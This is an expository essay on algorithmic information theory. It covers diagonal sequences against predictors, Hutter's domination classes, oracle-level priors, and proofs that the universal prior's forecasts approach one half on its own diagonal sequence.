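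Sequences like this take an extremely long time to compute. Legg proved that a single simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2^n steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of n bits or fewer for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits so far. The same method works with much higher limits, such as 2^(2^n).

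Legg's theorem therefore requires complex predictors only because of sequences that nobody could generate in practice, which makes the theorem less relevant to ordinary data than it first appears. But the simple predictor is also impractical, since after 50 bits it may need about 5 × 10^30 steps to make its next prediction.

Legg's last theorem is about what mathematicians can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with effectively checkable proofs and enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Legg applied Chaitin's method to statements of the form "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less".

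If a formal system proved such a statement for some very large n, a short search program like Chaitin's could find the proof and print the predictor it describes. But every predictor that satisfies the statement has a complexity of at least about n. So the system cannot prove such a statement for any very large n, even though infinitely many are true.

Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, the limit is around n = 1,000. He expects that beyond some point people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. However, the theorem only rules out proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity. Mathematicians can still prove that a predictor learns a narrower class, as Legg did for sequences that can be computed within a time limit.

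### What the construction costs

The construction needs very little information beyond the predictor itself. It does not need the predictor's program if it can submit strings to the predictor and read the forecasts. Accurate knowledge of the forecasts is necessary, though, because someone with only a rough idea of how the predictor works could easily choose the wrong bit when the two probabilities are close.

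The program computes one forecast for each new bit, so it runs for about as long as the predictor does. If the nth forecast takes n² steps, the first 1,000 forecasts take about 334 million steps. The program cannot skip ahead, because every forecast depends on all the earlier bits. A physical opponent using this method would need about as much computing power as the predictor, unless it had a shortcut.

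Restricting the data to sequences that are quick to compute does not help a predictor with the same restriction, because reversing a bit takes almost no extra computation. Legg notes that his argument works for any measure of complexity, including time and memory, under which reversing one bit adds little complexity. For example, a predictor that takes n² steps for its nth forecast fails on a sequence that takes barely more than n² steps per bit. A slower predictor may learn that sequence, but it will fail on its own diagonal sequence, which takes longer to compute.

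A predictor needs more computing time than the source of its data. Legg's simple predictor has that extra time when the sequence is computed within the 2^n limit. Any program that computes the predictor's own diagonal sequence must exceed this limit infinitely often, because otherwise the predictor would learn the sequence.

If the predictor is not computable, its diagonal sequence still exists, but the program above cannot produce it. The universal prior is one such predictor, and its forecasts approach 1/2 on its own diagonal sequence.

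### Comparison with the Berry construction

Both constructions work because probabilities have a fixed total. A distribution cannot give a high probability to every integer, just as a predictor cannot give more than 1/2 to both possible next bits. The Berry construction searches many objects for one that already has a very low probability, while the diagonal construction extends a single string, at least halving its probability at each step.

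The diagonal construction can reach a low probability much faster than a Berry search. A Berry search for an integer with a probability below 2^(−100) may have to check as many as 2^100 integers first, because that many can have a probability of 2^(−100) or more. A diagonal sequence reaches 2^(−100) in at most 100 steps, and in 31 steps for the predictor that gives a repeat a probability of 0.9.

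The opening bits of a diagonal sequence also combine a short description with a very low probability, as Dai wanted. Suppose the predictor takes 500 bits to write down and the fixed instructions take another 100. A program that prints the first million bits then needs about 641 bits, including 41 to record the number one million. The predictor gives this million-bit string a probability of at most 2^(−1,000,000).

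For a computable measure P, a single diagonal sequence is enough to show that domination fails, whereas Dai needed a series of objects. Let Q be the measure that puts all its probability on that sequence. Q gives the first n bits probability 1, while P gives them at most 2^(−n), so no constant bounds the ratio of Q to P as n grows. In the repeat-the-last-bit example, the ratio is two billion after ten bits. Like Dai's second argument, this one does not assume that short descriptions should get high probabilities.

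If P is not computable, some program still prints the Berry object, because it is a single integer, even if nobody can tell which program that is. An infinite diagonal sequence, by contrast, may have no program that generates it, and then no computable predictor can give every bit a probability of 1. About two weeks after he proposed the Berry argument, Dai used such a sequence against the universal prior in the same discussion.

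## Stronger distributions and the same argument one level up

The diagonal argument rules out a computable universal predictor. But a universal predictor might still be formalisable in a weaker sense, because people can define things that no program can compute, such as Berry's number B(n). We might require only that a program can approximate the predictor's probabilities, or only that they can be defined in a precise language. For each meaning of "formalisable", we can check whether one of the qualifying distributions dominates all the others.

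### A class that contains its own universal member

Sterkenburg presents Levin's semimeasures as an attempt to avoid diagonalisation, and he compares them with an older case from computability theory. No program can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every number, for the same reason that none can list all the computable sequences. Another program could use such a list f₁, f₂, f₃, … to compute g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, which is not on the list.

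A program can produce the list if functions may be undefined for some inputs, because every program then computes such a function. The function g is now on the list itself, say at position k. If g(k) had a value, it would equal g(k) + 1, but the program for g never halts on input k, so there is no contradiction.

Semimeasures do the same for probabilities, because they allow for machines that stop producing output. M, the mixture of all semi-computable semimeasures, is itself semi-computable, so it belongs to the class it dominates. In contrast, no computable measure dominates all computable measures.

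The simple diagonal program does not work against M because it would have to compare M(x0) with M(x1) to choose each bit. It only has estimates of these values that keep rising, so the smaller estimate may still overtake the larger. M's diagonal sequence is not computable, so M can fail to learn it and still learn every computable sequence.

### Runs of ones broken by single zeros

M avoids the contradiction only for the probabilities of whole strings, but a forecaster needs the probability that the next bit is 1, which is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose a program currently estimates M(x1) at 0.06 and M(x) at 0.10, a ratio of 0.6. If it then finds more programs that write x0, its estimate of M(x) may rise to 0.15, and the ratio falls to 0.4.

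Sterkenburg gives a short proof of Leike and Hutter's result that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. It reuses Putnam's sequence of long runs of 1s, each followed by a single 0. If a program could do this, a second program could find the runs. The second program would approximate M's forecasts of another 1 after 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel, until one estimate exceeded 1/2. It would then output that run and a 0, and search again from there. If the first three runs had lengths 3, 5 and 4, the sequence would begin 111011111011110.

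Because the estimates never fall, an estimate above 1/2 means the true forecast is also above 1/2. M would therefore give each 0 a probability below 1/2 and fail to learn a computable sequence, which is impossible.

M's forecasts are still limit-computable, so a forecaster could use the current estimates, but it has to decide in each round when to stop refining them. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes this decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make the decision, being able to approximate M does not give the forecaster a usable method.

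M is therefore universally optimal only if the "possible predictors" are those derived from semi-computable semimeasures. Sterkenburg doubts this is a natural class. The definition requires the probabilities of whole strings to be semi-computable, but a forecaster uses the ratios of these probabilities, which are harder to approximate.

### Which classes contain a universal member

In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) sorted measures and semimeasures into seven classes by how well a program can compute or approximate their values. For each pair of classes, he asked whether some member of one dominates every member of the other. The 49 answers follow from four results, and the table gives the main answers.

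| Type of distribution | Can one dominate all computable measures? | All semi-computable semimeasures? | All limit-computable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | No | No | No |
| Semi-computable | Yes, M | Yes, M | No |
| Limit-computable | Yes, normalised M | Yes, normalised M | No |

The universal member in the middle row has to be a semimeasure, because any semi-computable measure is also computable. Under a measure, the probabilities of all strings of length n add up to 1. Lower bounds on all but one of them therefore give an upper bound on the remaining one, and a program can keep improving the lower bounds until the upper and lower bounds on that probability are as close as needed.

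Hutter published the proofs in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (2005). His proof for distributions over the positive integers resembles Dai's second Berry argument but limits the search to finite blocks. He divides the integers into the blocks 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on, so that block n has 2^(n−1) members. For any distribution P, he defines a second distribution Q that gives probability 1/(n(n+1)) to the integer in block n to which P gives the lowest probability, and zero to all the others. The probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1.

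The lowest probability in a block cannot exceed the average, so P gives the chosen integer at most 1/2^(n−1). In block 20, Q gives its integer a probability of 1/420 and P gives it at most 1/524,288, so Q's probability is more than 1,200 times higher. This factor grows without limit, so P does not dominate Q. A program that can compute P exactly can also compute Q by comparing the finitely many values in each block. When a program can only estimate a distribution, Hutter first replaces it with one that can be computed exactly and is always at least a third as large.

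For the last column, Hutter proved that a function is limit-computable exactly when a machine with a halting oracle can compute it to any desired precision. In the less obvious direction, an ordinary program matches the oracle machine in the limit by simulating it. Whenever the machine would consult the oracle about whether some program halts, the simulation runs that program for t steps and treats it as non-halting if it is still running. The machine consults the oracle only finitely many times before it produces its output, so for large enough t all the substitute answers are correct and the simulation settles on the right output.

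The limit-computable distributions are exactly those that a machine with a halting oracle can compute. The proof that no computable distribution dominates all the computable ones still works if every program in it has access to the oracle, so no limit-computable distribution dominates all the limit-computable ones.

The semi-computable semimeasures are the largest of Hutter's seven classes that a limit-computable distribution can dominate. However, he notes that there is no largest such class in general. For any limit-computable P, there is a limit-computable Q that P does not dominate. The average of P and Q is also limit-computable, and it dominates Q as well as everything P dominates.

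Schmidhuber studied machines that can revise their earlier output and found a larger class that also has a universal member. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he allows revisions that never move the output backwards in dictionary order. Such a machine can produce the binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips halts. It runs all programs in parallel and raises its estimate of Ω whenever one halts. Each digit eventually settles, but the machine has no way to determine when.

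The corresponding distributions are the cumulatively enumerable measures. A program can approximate from below the total probability that such a measure assigns to all strings after x in dictionary order. The universal member of this class dominates M and, unlike M, learns the digits of Ω. It is also limit-computable, so Schmidhuber recommends it over M in *The New AI* (2003) to anyone who wants a limit-computable universal measure. Hutter's result implies that it still does not dominate every limit-computable measure.

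Schmidhuber also considered machines that may revise their output, provided that each bit changes only finitely often. He called anything such a machine can produce "formally describable". In Dai's 2009 discussion, Demski noted that the universal distribution over these descriptions is not even limit-computable. He suggested approximating part of it by using a theorem prover to show that particular descriptions settle.

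### Predictors with a halting oracle

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) gives the universal prior's own diagonal sequence and the digits of Ω as examples of sequences that defeat it. He cites them in reply to the idea that anything the prior cannot predict must be random. Both have exact definitions, but neither is computable.

For Ω, Aaronson uses a counting argument. Suppose M gave the first million digits a probability above 2^(−999,000). Fewer than 2^999,000 strings of that length can have such a high probability. A program could list these strings as M's estimates for them passed the threshold and identify the right one by its position in the list, which takes 999,000 bits to write down. This would save about 1,000 bits compared with writing out the digits, minus the bits needed for the number one million and some fixed instructions.

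But Ω's digits are incompressible, meaning that any program that prints the first n of them needs at least n bits, minus a fixed constant. M therefore can't give them much more probability than a fair coin does. Aaronson's upper bound on M's probability for the first n digits is of the order of n/2^n, so M's total loss can be only about log n bits plus a constant lower than the coin's.

A stronger predictor can learn both sequences. Let M′(x) be the probability that the universal machine's output begins with x when the machine has a halting oracle and is fed coin flips as before. M′ dominates every measure that a machine with a halting oracle can compute. Such a machine can compute the digits of Ω by asking the oracle whether a program that searches for proof that Ω exceeds a given fraction ever halts. It can also compute M's diagonal sequence, because M's forecasts are limit-computable.

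The oracle cannot determine which machines equipped with it halt. That requires a second, stronger oracle, and a machine with that oracle can compute a sequence that defeats M′.

| Predictor | What it is guaranteed to learn | What can compute its diagonal sequence |
|---|---|---|
| A computable predictor | Depends on the predictor | An ordinary program |
| M | Every computable sequence | A program with a halting oracle |
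| M′ | Every sequence that a program with a halting oracle can compute | A program with an oracle for the halting of oracle-equipped machines |

(As before, good estimates are enough to build a diagonal sequence, even if they do not settle exact ties.)

Sterkenburg notes that his two diagonal proofs work at every level of this hierarchy. The simple construction defeats any predictor that a machine with the relevant oracle can compute. The construction with runs of 1s defeats any predictor whose forecasts such a machine can only approximate from below. Aaronson is very reluctant to suppose that the laws of physics have uncomputable powers, so he doesn't expect to find such sequences in nature.

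### Distributions defined in a language

We can also combine the whole hierarchy in one mixture, A, with weight 1/2 on M, 1/4 on M′, 1/8 on the next prior, and so on. A dominates every measure at every level. Together the levels contain exactly the measures that we can define in the language of arithmetic, using whole numbers, addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". A cannot be one of them, because no measure dominates all the others at its own level. But we can define A in a richer language.

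Alfred Tarski's theorem explains why the language has to be richer. As *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* puts it informally, arithmetical truth cannot be defined in arithmetic, and the same holds for any sufficiently strong formal system. Sentences can be numbered, so arithmetic can express claims about sentences as claims about numbers. If it also had a formula for "sentence number n is true", we could construct a sentence, numbered s, that is equivalent to "sentence number s is not true". That sentence would be true exactly if it were not true, so arithmetic cannot have such a formula.

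Berry's paradox gives another proof that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. If one did, arithmetic could also express "this formula defines this number". A formula with fewer than a million symbols could then define the least number that no such formula defines, which is a contradiction.

Before his 2005 post, Dai had proposed going past all the oracles to set theory, which can define A and far more. In his proposal, each description of an object adds n^(−l) to the object's probability, where l is the length of the description and n is the number of symbols in the alphabet. For the total to be finite, no valid description can be the beginning of another, as with programs.

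Nobody could work out all the probabilities in this prior, even in the limit. In a later discussion, a commenter asked Dai about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Dai replied that the description should add to the probability of 0 if the hypothesis is true and to the probability of 1 if it is false. He compared this difficulty to not knowing how to use the original universal prior and thought a general theory of uncertainty about mathematics might resolve both.

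Dai's set-theoretic prior is formalisable if a definition is enough, whether or not anyone can use it. Dai also found a gap in the prior, which gives zero probability to a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory, because by Tarski's theorem such a device has no description in the language of set theory.

### Which hypotheses get zero probability

Dai made the same objection to the universal prior with a story about aliens who sell halting oracles. He added that the problem recurs with a more powerful type of computer, because the new prior gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for that computer. He suspected that every formal prior would rule out something that people consider very unlikely but possible.

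A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* objected that the universal prior assigns probabilities to data, not to claims about devices, and that any finite record has a positive probability. The artificial intelligence in Dai's story should not have attributed the box's success to chance. Suppose the box correctly identifies which of the first million programs halt. A short program can print all the answers if it contains the number of these programs that halt. It runs the million programs in parallel until that many have halted, then reports that the rest never will.

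The number takes about 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 500 bits, M gives the box's whole record a probability of at least about 2^(−520), while a million coin flips would match it with probability 2^(−1,000,000). M's total loss over the million answers is therefore at most about 520 bits.

Another commenter pointed out that M would learn to rely on the box. Suppose people query the box about various programs and then run them. Predicting that a program will keep running whenever the box labels it non-halting is a computable strategy, because the box's answers are part of the data. M gives this strategy some weight, which grows as its predictions succeed.

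M assigns zero probability to the claim that the box will answer correctly for every program. If the box did so, its answers would form an uncomputable sequence, and M's probability for the first n answers would approach zero as n grows. The probability would fall slowly, because doubling n adds only about 1 bit to the upper bound on M's total loss.

In *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, Ben Goertzel (2005) argued that no evidence available to a finite mind can distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with my resources", and concluded that a correct model of such a mind's reasoning should give the two claims the same probability. The claims differ about questions nobody has asked yet, since a box with limited resources must eventually fail, but no finite record can show that a box has no limit. Dai's complaint about the halting oracle is therefore weak if probabilities matter only for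 predicting finite data. It is stronger if a prior should also represent what people believe about whether a box has no limit.

A diagonal sequence makes Dai's complaint more precise. Any probability distribution P over sequences assigns the first n bits of its own diagonal sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it assigns the infinite sequence probability zero. Suppose aliens sold a box that they said printed this sequence. After a thousand correct bits, people who had worked out the sequence for themselves would probably believe them, but P would have assigned those bits a probability of at most 2^(−1,000). With the halting oracle, the probability declines slowly enough to help the predictor, whereas here it at least halves with each bit.

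Every prior must give zero probability to some infinite sequences, because there are uncountably many of them and a distribution can give positive probability to only countably many. This is an objection to a prior only when someone can describe the sequence, and we can describe P's diagonal sequence in one sentence once we have defined P. The mathematics does not settle whether a reasonable person should have taken that sequence seriously beforehand.

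### All distributions at once or one at a time

Dai wanted a method of induction that, for any formal language, gives some probability to a device that decides which of that language's sentences are true, or else a good reason for giving such devices zero probability. One commenter was working on a version of Solomonoff induction for second-order logic, which can make claims about all sets of objects as well as the objects themselves. The commenter questioned the phrase "any formal language", because for any set of languages it might cover, a definition of truth for all of them would lie outside every language in the set. The commenter doubted that this was a fault of induction, and Dai agreed that Tarski's result affects more than induction.

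They also argued about whether second-order logic could describe Dai's device. The commenter proposed a device that labels a sentence true if it holds within every set in a background theory of sets. Dai replied that the two devices would give different answers for the sentence "the axioms of this theory imply a falsehood". His device would label it false if the axioms were consistent, but the commenter's would label it true, because Dai thought that only the whole universe of sets, which is too big to be a set, could satisfy the axioms. The commenter answered that some sets can satisfy the axioms of set theory, and they did not settle the matter.

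Given any distribution P over the integers, Hutter's block construction produces another distribution that P does not dominate. So no distribution dominates all distributions. This theorem covers all distributions, including those that nobody can define, and involves no paradox.

If a language can express arithmetic and define P, it can also define the rival Q, because Q's definition only adds a description of the blocks to P's. So no distribution definable in the language dominates all the others definable in it. Dai placed his rival at most one level above P in Tarski's hierarchy, and Hutter's construction gives a rival at P's own level. A mixture of all the distributions definable in the language does dominate them, but only a richer language can define that mixture.

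We need to specify a language when we say that no definable distribution dominates all definable distributions. If "definable" had one fixed meaning that covered this sentence, we could define a mixture of all the definable distributions. This mixture would be definable and would dominate all the others, which the block construction rules out. Whitehead and Russell's "nameable" similarly needs an order.

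Dai noted that philosophers have studied whether it makes sense to talk about everything in an "indefinitely extensible" totality, one in which any definite collection of members leads to a further member outside it. His fallback was to refute each proposed prior separately. This works whether or not such talk makes sense, because anyone who proposes a prior has to define it in some language, and the theorem for that language applies.

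Definable priors need a separate theorem for each language, but a single theorem covers every computable predictor. This is because arithmetic can define "computable", and if the Church–Turing thesis is right, no richer language will add new procedures that a person could follow.

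## Why the universal prior's predictions approach fifty percent

In June 2009, Dai imagined a game in which M and a program that always predicts 0 each predict the next bit of a sequence. A machine with a halting oracle supplies M's own diagonal sequence, so M is wrong in every round. The program scores whenever M predicts 1, which happens infinitely often because a long enough run of 1s would lead M to predict another. The program's lead over M therefore grows without limit.

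Yudkowsky thought the scoring was unfair, because the theorems about M concern probabilities. Measured by log loss, no computable predictor can beat M by more than a fixed amount, even if the data are uncomputable. He compared the game to choosing between two doors when the tiger is always behind the one the player is about to open. He expected M to respond by assigning "probabilities closer and closer to exactly 50%". M would still give the wrong bit the higher probability every time, but by such small margins that its total log loss would be only a finite amount greater than that of a predictor that always assigned 50%.

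Yudkowsky claimed without proof that the probabilities approach 50 percent. He was right, and the proof requires little more than the fact that M dominates the fair coin.

### The proof

M describes the output of a universal machine fed with coin flips. The first few flips may spell out an instruction to copy all the remaining flips to the output. If this instruction takes 10 bits, it occurs with probability 2^(−10), and the output is then a series of fair coin flips. M therefore gives every string of n bits a probability of at least c × 2^(−n), where c is 2^(−10) in this example and in general depends on the universal machine.

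Now let the data be M's diagonal sequence. M gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, so we can write this probability in round t as 1/2 − dₜ, where the shortfall dₜ is never negative. The proof has three steps:

1. The probabilities M gives to the first n bits multiply to its probability for the whole string, which is at least c × 2^(−n).
2. Multiplying both sides by 2^n gives (1 − 2d₁)(1 − 2d₂)…(1 − 2dₙ) ≥ c.
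3. Since 1 − u is never more than e^(−u), the product is at most e^(−2(d₁ + … + dₙ)). Taking natural logarithms gives

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ ½ ln(1/c)

The bound on the right does not depend on n, so the shortfalls have a finite sum over the infinite sequence. They therefore approach zero, and M's probability for the bit that occurs approaches 1/2.

If c is 2^(−10), the shortfalls add up to at most 3.47, and at most 343 rounds can have a shortfall of 0.01 or more. Each such round multiplies the product in step 2 by 0.98 or less, so 344 of them would bring it below 2^(−10).

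| Shortfall | M's probability for the bit that occurs | Greatest possible number of such rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0.25 or less | 10 |
| 0.1 or more | 0.4 or less | 31 |
| 0.01 or more | 0.49 or less | 343 |
| 0.001 or more | 0.499 or less | 3,462 |

The theorem does not limit when these rounds occur. One of the 343 could come after a trillion rounds in which M's forecasts were almost exactly 1/2. But the average shortfall over the first million rounds is at most about 0.0000035.

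The same calculation confirms what Yudkowsky expected about log loss. In each round, the coin loses 1 bit and M loses 1 bit plus −log(1 − 2dₜ). It follows from step 2 that these extra amounts total at most log(1/c), or 10 bits, over the whole sequence.

On its own diagonal sequence, M never does better than the coin in any round, so it never recovers any of its extra loss. This, together with domination, makes the forecasts converge. Domination alone would not be enough, because on most sequences a predictor can make up for bad forecasts in some rounds with better ones in others.

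The figure of one half comes from comparing M with a fair coin. Suppose we instead use a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7, and in each round choose a bit to which M assigns no more probability than the coin does. Such a bit always exists, because the coin's two probabilities add up to 1 and M's add up to at most 1. By the same argument, M's probability for the chosen bit approaches the coin's, which is 0.7 for a 1 and 0.3 for a 0.

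### When the two probabilities add up to less than 1

M is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1. A participant in the online discussion *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* warned that anyone checking Yudkowsky's claim must take this difference from ordinary measures seriously.

The proof also works for semimeasures. Under a measure, a bit with probability below 1/2 is always the less likely one, but a semimeasure can put both bits below 1/2. For example, M might give 0 a probability of 0.45 and 1 a probability of 0.40, with the remaining 0.15 assigned to neither. We therefore define M's diagonal sequence as taking the less likely bit each time, with ties going to 0. The two probabilities sum to at most 1, so that bit's probability is at most 1/2 and the shortfall is still never negative. M also still dominates the coin. If M gives the empty string a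 probability below 1, its forecasts multiply to slightly more than its probability for the whole string, which only helps the inequality in step 1.

The other bit's probability also approaches 1/2. It is at least 1/2 − dₜ, because it is the larger of the two, and at most 1/2 + dₜ, because the total is at most 1. The missing probability is therefore at most 2dₜ, so it approaches 0. In the example, the shortfall is 0.10, so at most 0.20 is missing.

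The program described earlier outputs a 1 whenever the probability of a 1 is below 1/2, even if a 0 is less likely. With this rule, the proof applies only to the probability of the bit that occurs.

Solomonoff's normalised version of M has the same diagonal sequence as M, because rescaling the two probabilities does not change which is smaller. Normalising raises the probability of the bit that occurs, but never above 1/2, so the normalised forecasts also approach 1/2.

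### A mixture of five predictors

The theorem applies to any mixture that includes the fair coin. Consider a mixture with these weights:

- 1/2 on the fair coin
- 1/4 on the sequence of all 0s
- 1/8 on the sequence of all 1s
- 1/16 on 0101…
- 1/16 on 1010…

For the first bit, the coin contributes 1/4 to the probability of a 1, the all-1s predictor contributes 1/8, and the predictor of 1010… contributes 1/16. The total is 7/16, so 1 is the less likely bit and the diagonal sequence begins with it. This eliminates the predictors of all 0s and of 0101…, which gave a first bit of 1 probability zero. The next two bits eliminate the other predictors, leaving only the coin.

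| Round | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Bit that occurs | Coin's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/16 | 7/16 | 1 | 4/7 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 onwards | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The mixture gives the string 100 a probability of 7/16 × 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/16, and the coin gives it 1/8. The mixture's regret against the coin is therefore 1 bit, the most it can be when the coin starts with a weight of 1/2. After this string, the mixture and the coin always make the same forecast.

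The last column suggests another way to understand the proof. A shortfall of dₜ multiplies the coin's weight in the mixture by 1/(1 − 2dₜ), so every bad forecast increases that weight. The weight starts at c or more and can't rise above 1, which limits how many bad forecasts there can be. It reaches 1 after three rounds in this example, but may never do so in M, because other predictors whose forecasts are also close to 1/2 can keep some of the weight.

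Every round from the fourth on is a tie, so the diagonal sequence is 1 followed by 0s forever. The mixture never learns this simple pattern because none of its predictors forecasts it.

Without the coin, a mixture's forecasts need not approach 1/2. The earlier mixture, which combines a predictor that gives repeats probability 0.9 with one that gives changes probability 0.9, has the diagonal sequence 0010 0010…. After the first bit, the probability it gives the bit that occurs alternates between 0.5 and 0.18 forever. If the coin had a weight of even one in a thousand, the mixture would have a different diagonal sequence, on which its forecasts would approach 1/2.

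### Laplace's rule approaches one half too slowly

A predictor's forecasts can approach 1/2 on its diagonal sequence even if the predictor does not dominate the coin. For example, the diagonal sequence for Laplace's rule is 0101…. The rule gives each 0 a probability of exactly 1/2, because the earlier bits contain as many 0s as 1s. Before each 1, there has been one more 0 than 1, so the rule gives the 1 a probability below 1/2. These probabilities are 1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 4/9 and so on, approaching 1/2.

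The shortfalls in the even-numbered rounds are therefore 1/6, 1/10, 1/14, 1/18 and so on. They approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Laplace's regret against the coin on this sequence is about ½ log n − 0.33 bits after n rounds.

| Rounds | Regret of Laplace's rule against the coin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 bits |
| 1,000 | 4.7 bits |
| 1 million | 9.6 bits |
| 1 billion | 14.6 bits |

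This regret is unbounded, so Laplace's rule does not dominate the coin. M's forecasts must approach 1/2 quickly enough to keep its total regret finite. A shortfall may still occur late in the sequence, but M's shortfalls can't all be as large as Laplace's.

### The sequence passes every test for randomness

Short programs can print the diagonal sequences of the small mixture and Laplace's rule. M's diagonal sequence, however, is Martin-Löf random, which means that it passes every effective statistical test for fair coin tosses.

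Per Martin-Löf introduced this definition in 1966. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, illustrates it with a test that checks whether every third bit is a 0. A fair coin has a 1/2 chance of passing the first check, a 1/4 chance of passing the first two, and so on. If a sequence passes every check, it has a regularity that coin tosses would have with probability zero, so it isn't random. Martin-Löf's definition rules out every regularity that a program can test for in stages that a coin would pass with probability at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

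Levin found an equivalent definition that uses M. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when, for some constant k, M gives its first n bits a probability of at most k × 2^(−n) for every n. This means that M never does better than the coin by more than a fixed number of bits. If every third bit were a 0, a predictor that gave those 0s probability 1 would beat the coin by one more bit every three rounds. M would match that gain to within a constant, so no k would be large enough.

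M's diagonal sequence meets Levin's condition with k = 1 because M gives the sequence's first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n). Hutter and Muchnik (2007) mention the diagonal rule in a footnote to *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* as one way to build a random sequence.

In M's diagonal sequence, 0s and 1s are about equally common. Suppose 60 percent of the first million bits were 0s. Laplace's rule, which estimates the proportion from the earlier bits, would lose about 971,000 bits in total. If a program of about 100 bits can compute Laplace's rule, M loses at most about 100 bits more, so its loss would also be about 971,000 bits. But M loses at least 1 bit per round on its diagonal sequence, or at least a million in all, so the proportion cannot be 60 percent. The same calculation shows that between 49.3 and 50.7 percent of the first million bits are 0s, and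 the share approaches one half as the sequence goes on. M's forecasts therefore approach the overall frequency of 1s, though this does not settle whether they are well calibrated in a stricter sense.

The argument applies to more elaborate patterns too. If a 500-bit program can compute a predictor, that predictor can outscore the coin by at most about 500 bits on M's diagonal sequence, however long the game lasts. Yudkowsky noted that no computable algorithm could predict the bits correctly, and Levin's condition implies that none can gain a steady advantage over the coin either.

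### Every guess wrong at almost no cost

Dai showed that the program that always predicts 0 gets infinitely many points in his game, but not how often it scores. Since the sequence is random, the program is right in about half of all rounds, as is a program that always predicts 1 or one that alternates. M's best guess, the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, is never right (if we count a tie as a guess of 1).

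The table compares scores after a million rounds, again assuming that c is 2^(−10).

| Forecaster | Correct guesses | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 1,000,000 to 1,000,010 bits |
| Fair coin | No preferred guess | 1,000,000 bits |
| Probability 0.6 for a 0 every time | About 500,000 | About 1,029,000 bits |
| Probability 1 for a 0 every time | About 500,000 | Infinite |

The program that always predicts 0 does well only because the game does not score confidence. If it gives 0 a probability of 0.6, it gains about 0.26 bits when it is right and loses about 0.32 bits when it is wrong, relative to a fair coin that gives each bit a probability of 0.5. Since it is right only half the time, it falls further and further behind the coin. M's log loss is much lower than the program's, even though M never guesses correctly.

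This is possible because M guesses the same bit whether it prefers that bit slightly or strongly. If M gives the bit that occurs a probability of 0.499999, its guess is wrong, just as it would be at 0.01. Its log loss exceeds that of a 1/2 forecast by about 0.000003 bits in the first case and 5.6 bits in the second. M gets no credit in Dai's game for forecasting almost exactly 1/2, which matters if a decision depends only on which bit is more likely.

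Dai answered that some theorems about M do concern the number of errors, and he quoted a result of Hutter's that compares the errors of Solomonoff's method with those of a forecaster who knows the true source. That result is about expected errors when the data come from a computable measure. If the source is a fair coin, the expectation is an average over all sequences the coin could produce, and M's diagonal sequence has probability zero. So M can be wrong in every round of this sequence without contradicting the theorem. The bound on log loss, by contrast, holds for every individual sequence.

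### Random sequences on which the forecasts do not settle

M's total loss stays within a fixed distance of the coin's on every random sequence. Domination limits how far M's loss can rise above the coin's, and Levin's condition limits how far it can fall below. This might suggest that M's forecasts approach 1/2 on all random sequences, not only on its own diagonal sequence. A standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi stated a more general version of this as a theorem.

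In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, Hutter (2003) pointed out that the published proof was incomplete and offered a prize of 128 euros for a solution. On a random sequence, the ratio of M's probability for the first n bits to the coin's stays between two positive constants. The proof assumed, without proving it, that this ratio also approaches a limit, in which case M's forecasts would have to approach the coin's.

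But a ratio can stay between two constants without converging. If it alternated between 0.6 and 0.8, M's probability for the bit that occurs would alternate between 2/3 and 3/8. This can't happen on M's own diagonal sequence, because M never gives the bit that occurs a probability above 1/2, so the ratio never rises. Since the ratio also stays above c, it must approach a positive limit, which is the step missing from the textbook proof.

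Hutter and Muchnik proved that a universal prior's predictions do not approach 1/2 on every random sequence. Their counterexample consists of a universal prior, M, and a random sequence, α. Bit n of α is 0 if M gives the resulting n-bit string a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. M therefore never gives the first n bits of α a higher probability than a fair coin would, which makes α random. Unlike the diagonal rule, this rule limits the probability of the whole string rather than each prediction. If M's probability for the string so far is far enough below the coin's, M can give the next bit a probability above 1/2.

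A program can approximate α by applying this rule to its current estimates of M. As those estimates rise, the approximations to α move only forwards in dictionary order. Hutter and Muchnik used this property to define a semi-computable predictor, ν, that spreads its probability evenly, like a fair coin, but only over the sequences that come before α. If the data so far match α and α's next bit is 0, any continuation with a 1 in that position comes after α, so ν gives the 0 a probability of 1.

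They then combined ν with M:

M′(x) = (8/9) ν(x) + (1/9) M(x)

M′ is at least one ninth of M everywhere, so it also dominates every semi-computable semimeasure and is itself a universal prior. Yet it gives a 0 in α a probability of at least 2/3 whenever the next bit is a 1. If the 0 is bit n, ν gives the string ending in this 0 a probability of at least 2^(−n−1), because every continuation with another 0 comes before α. M gives the string before this 0 a probability of at most four times 2^(−n−1). After weighting, M′ gives the 0 a probability of at least 8/(8 + 4), or 2/3.

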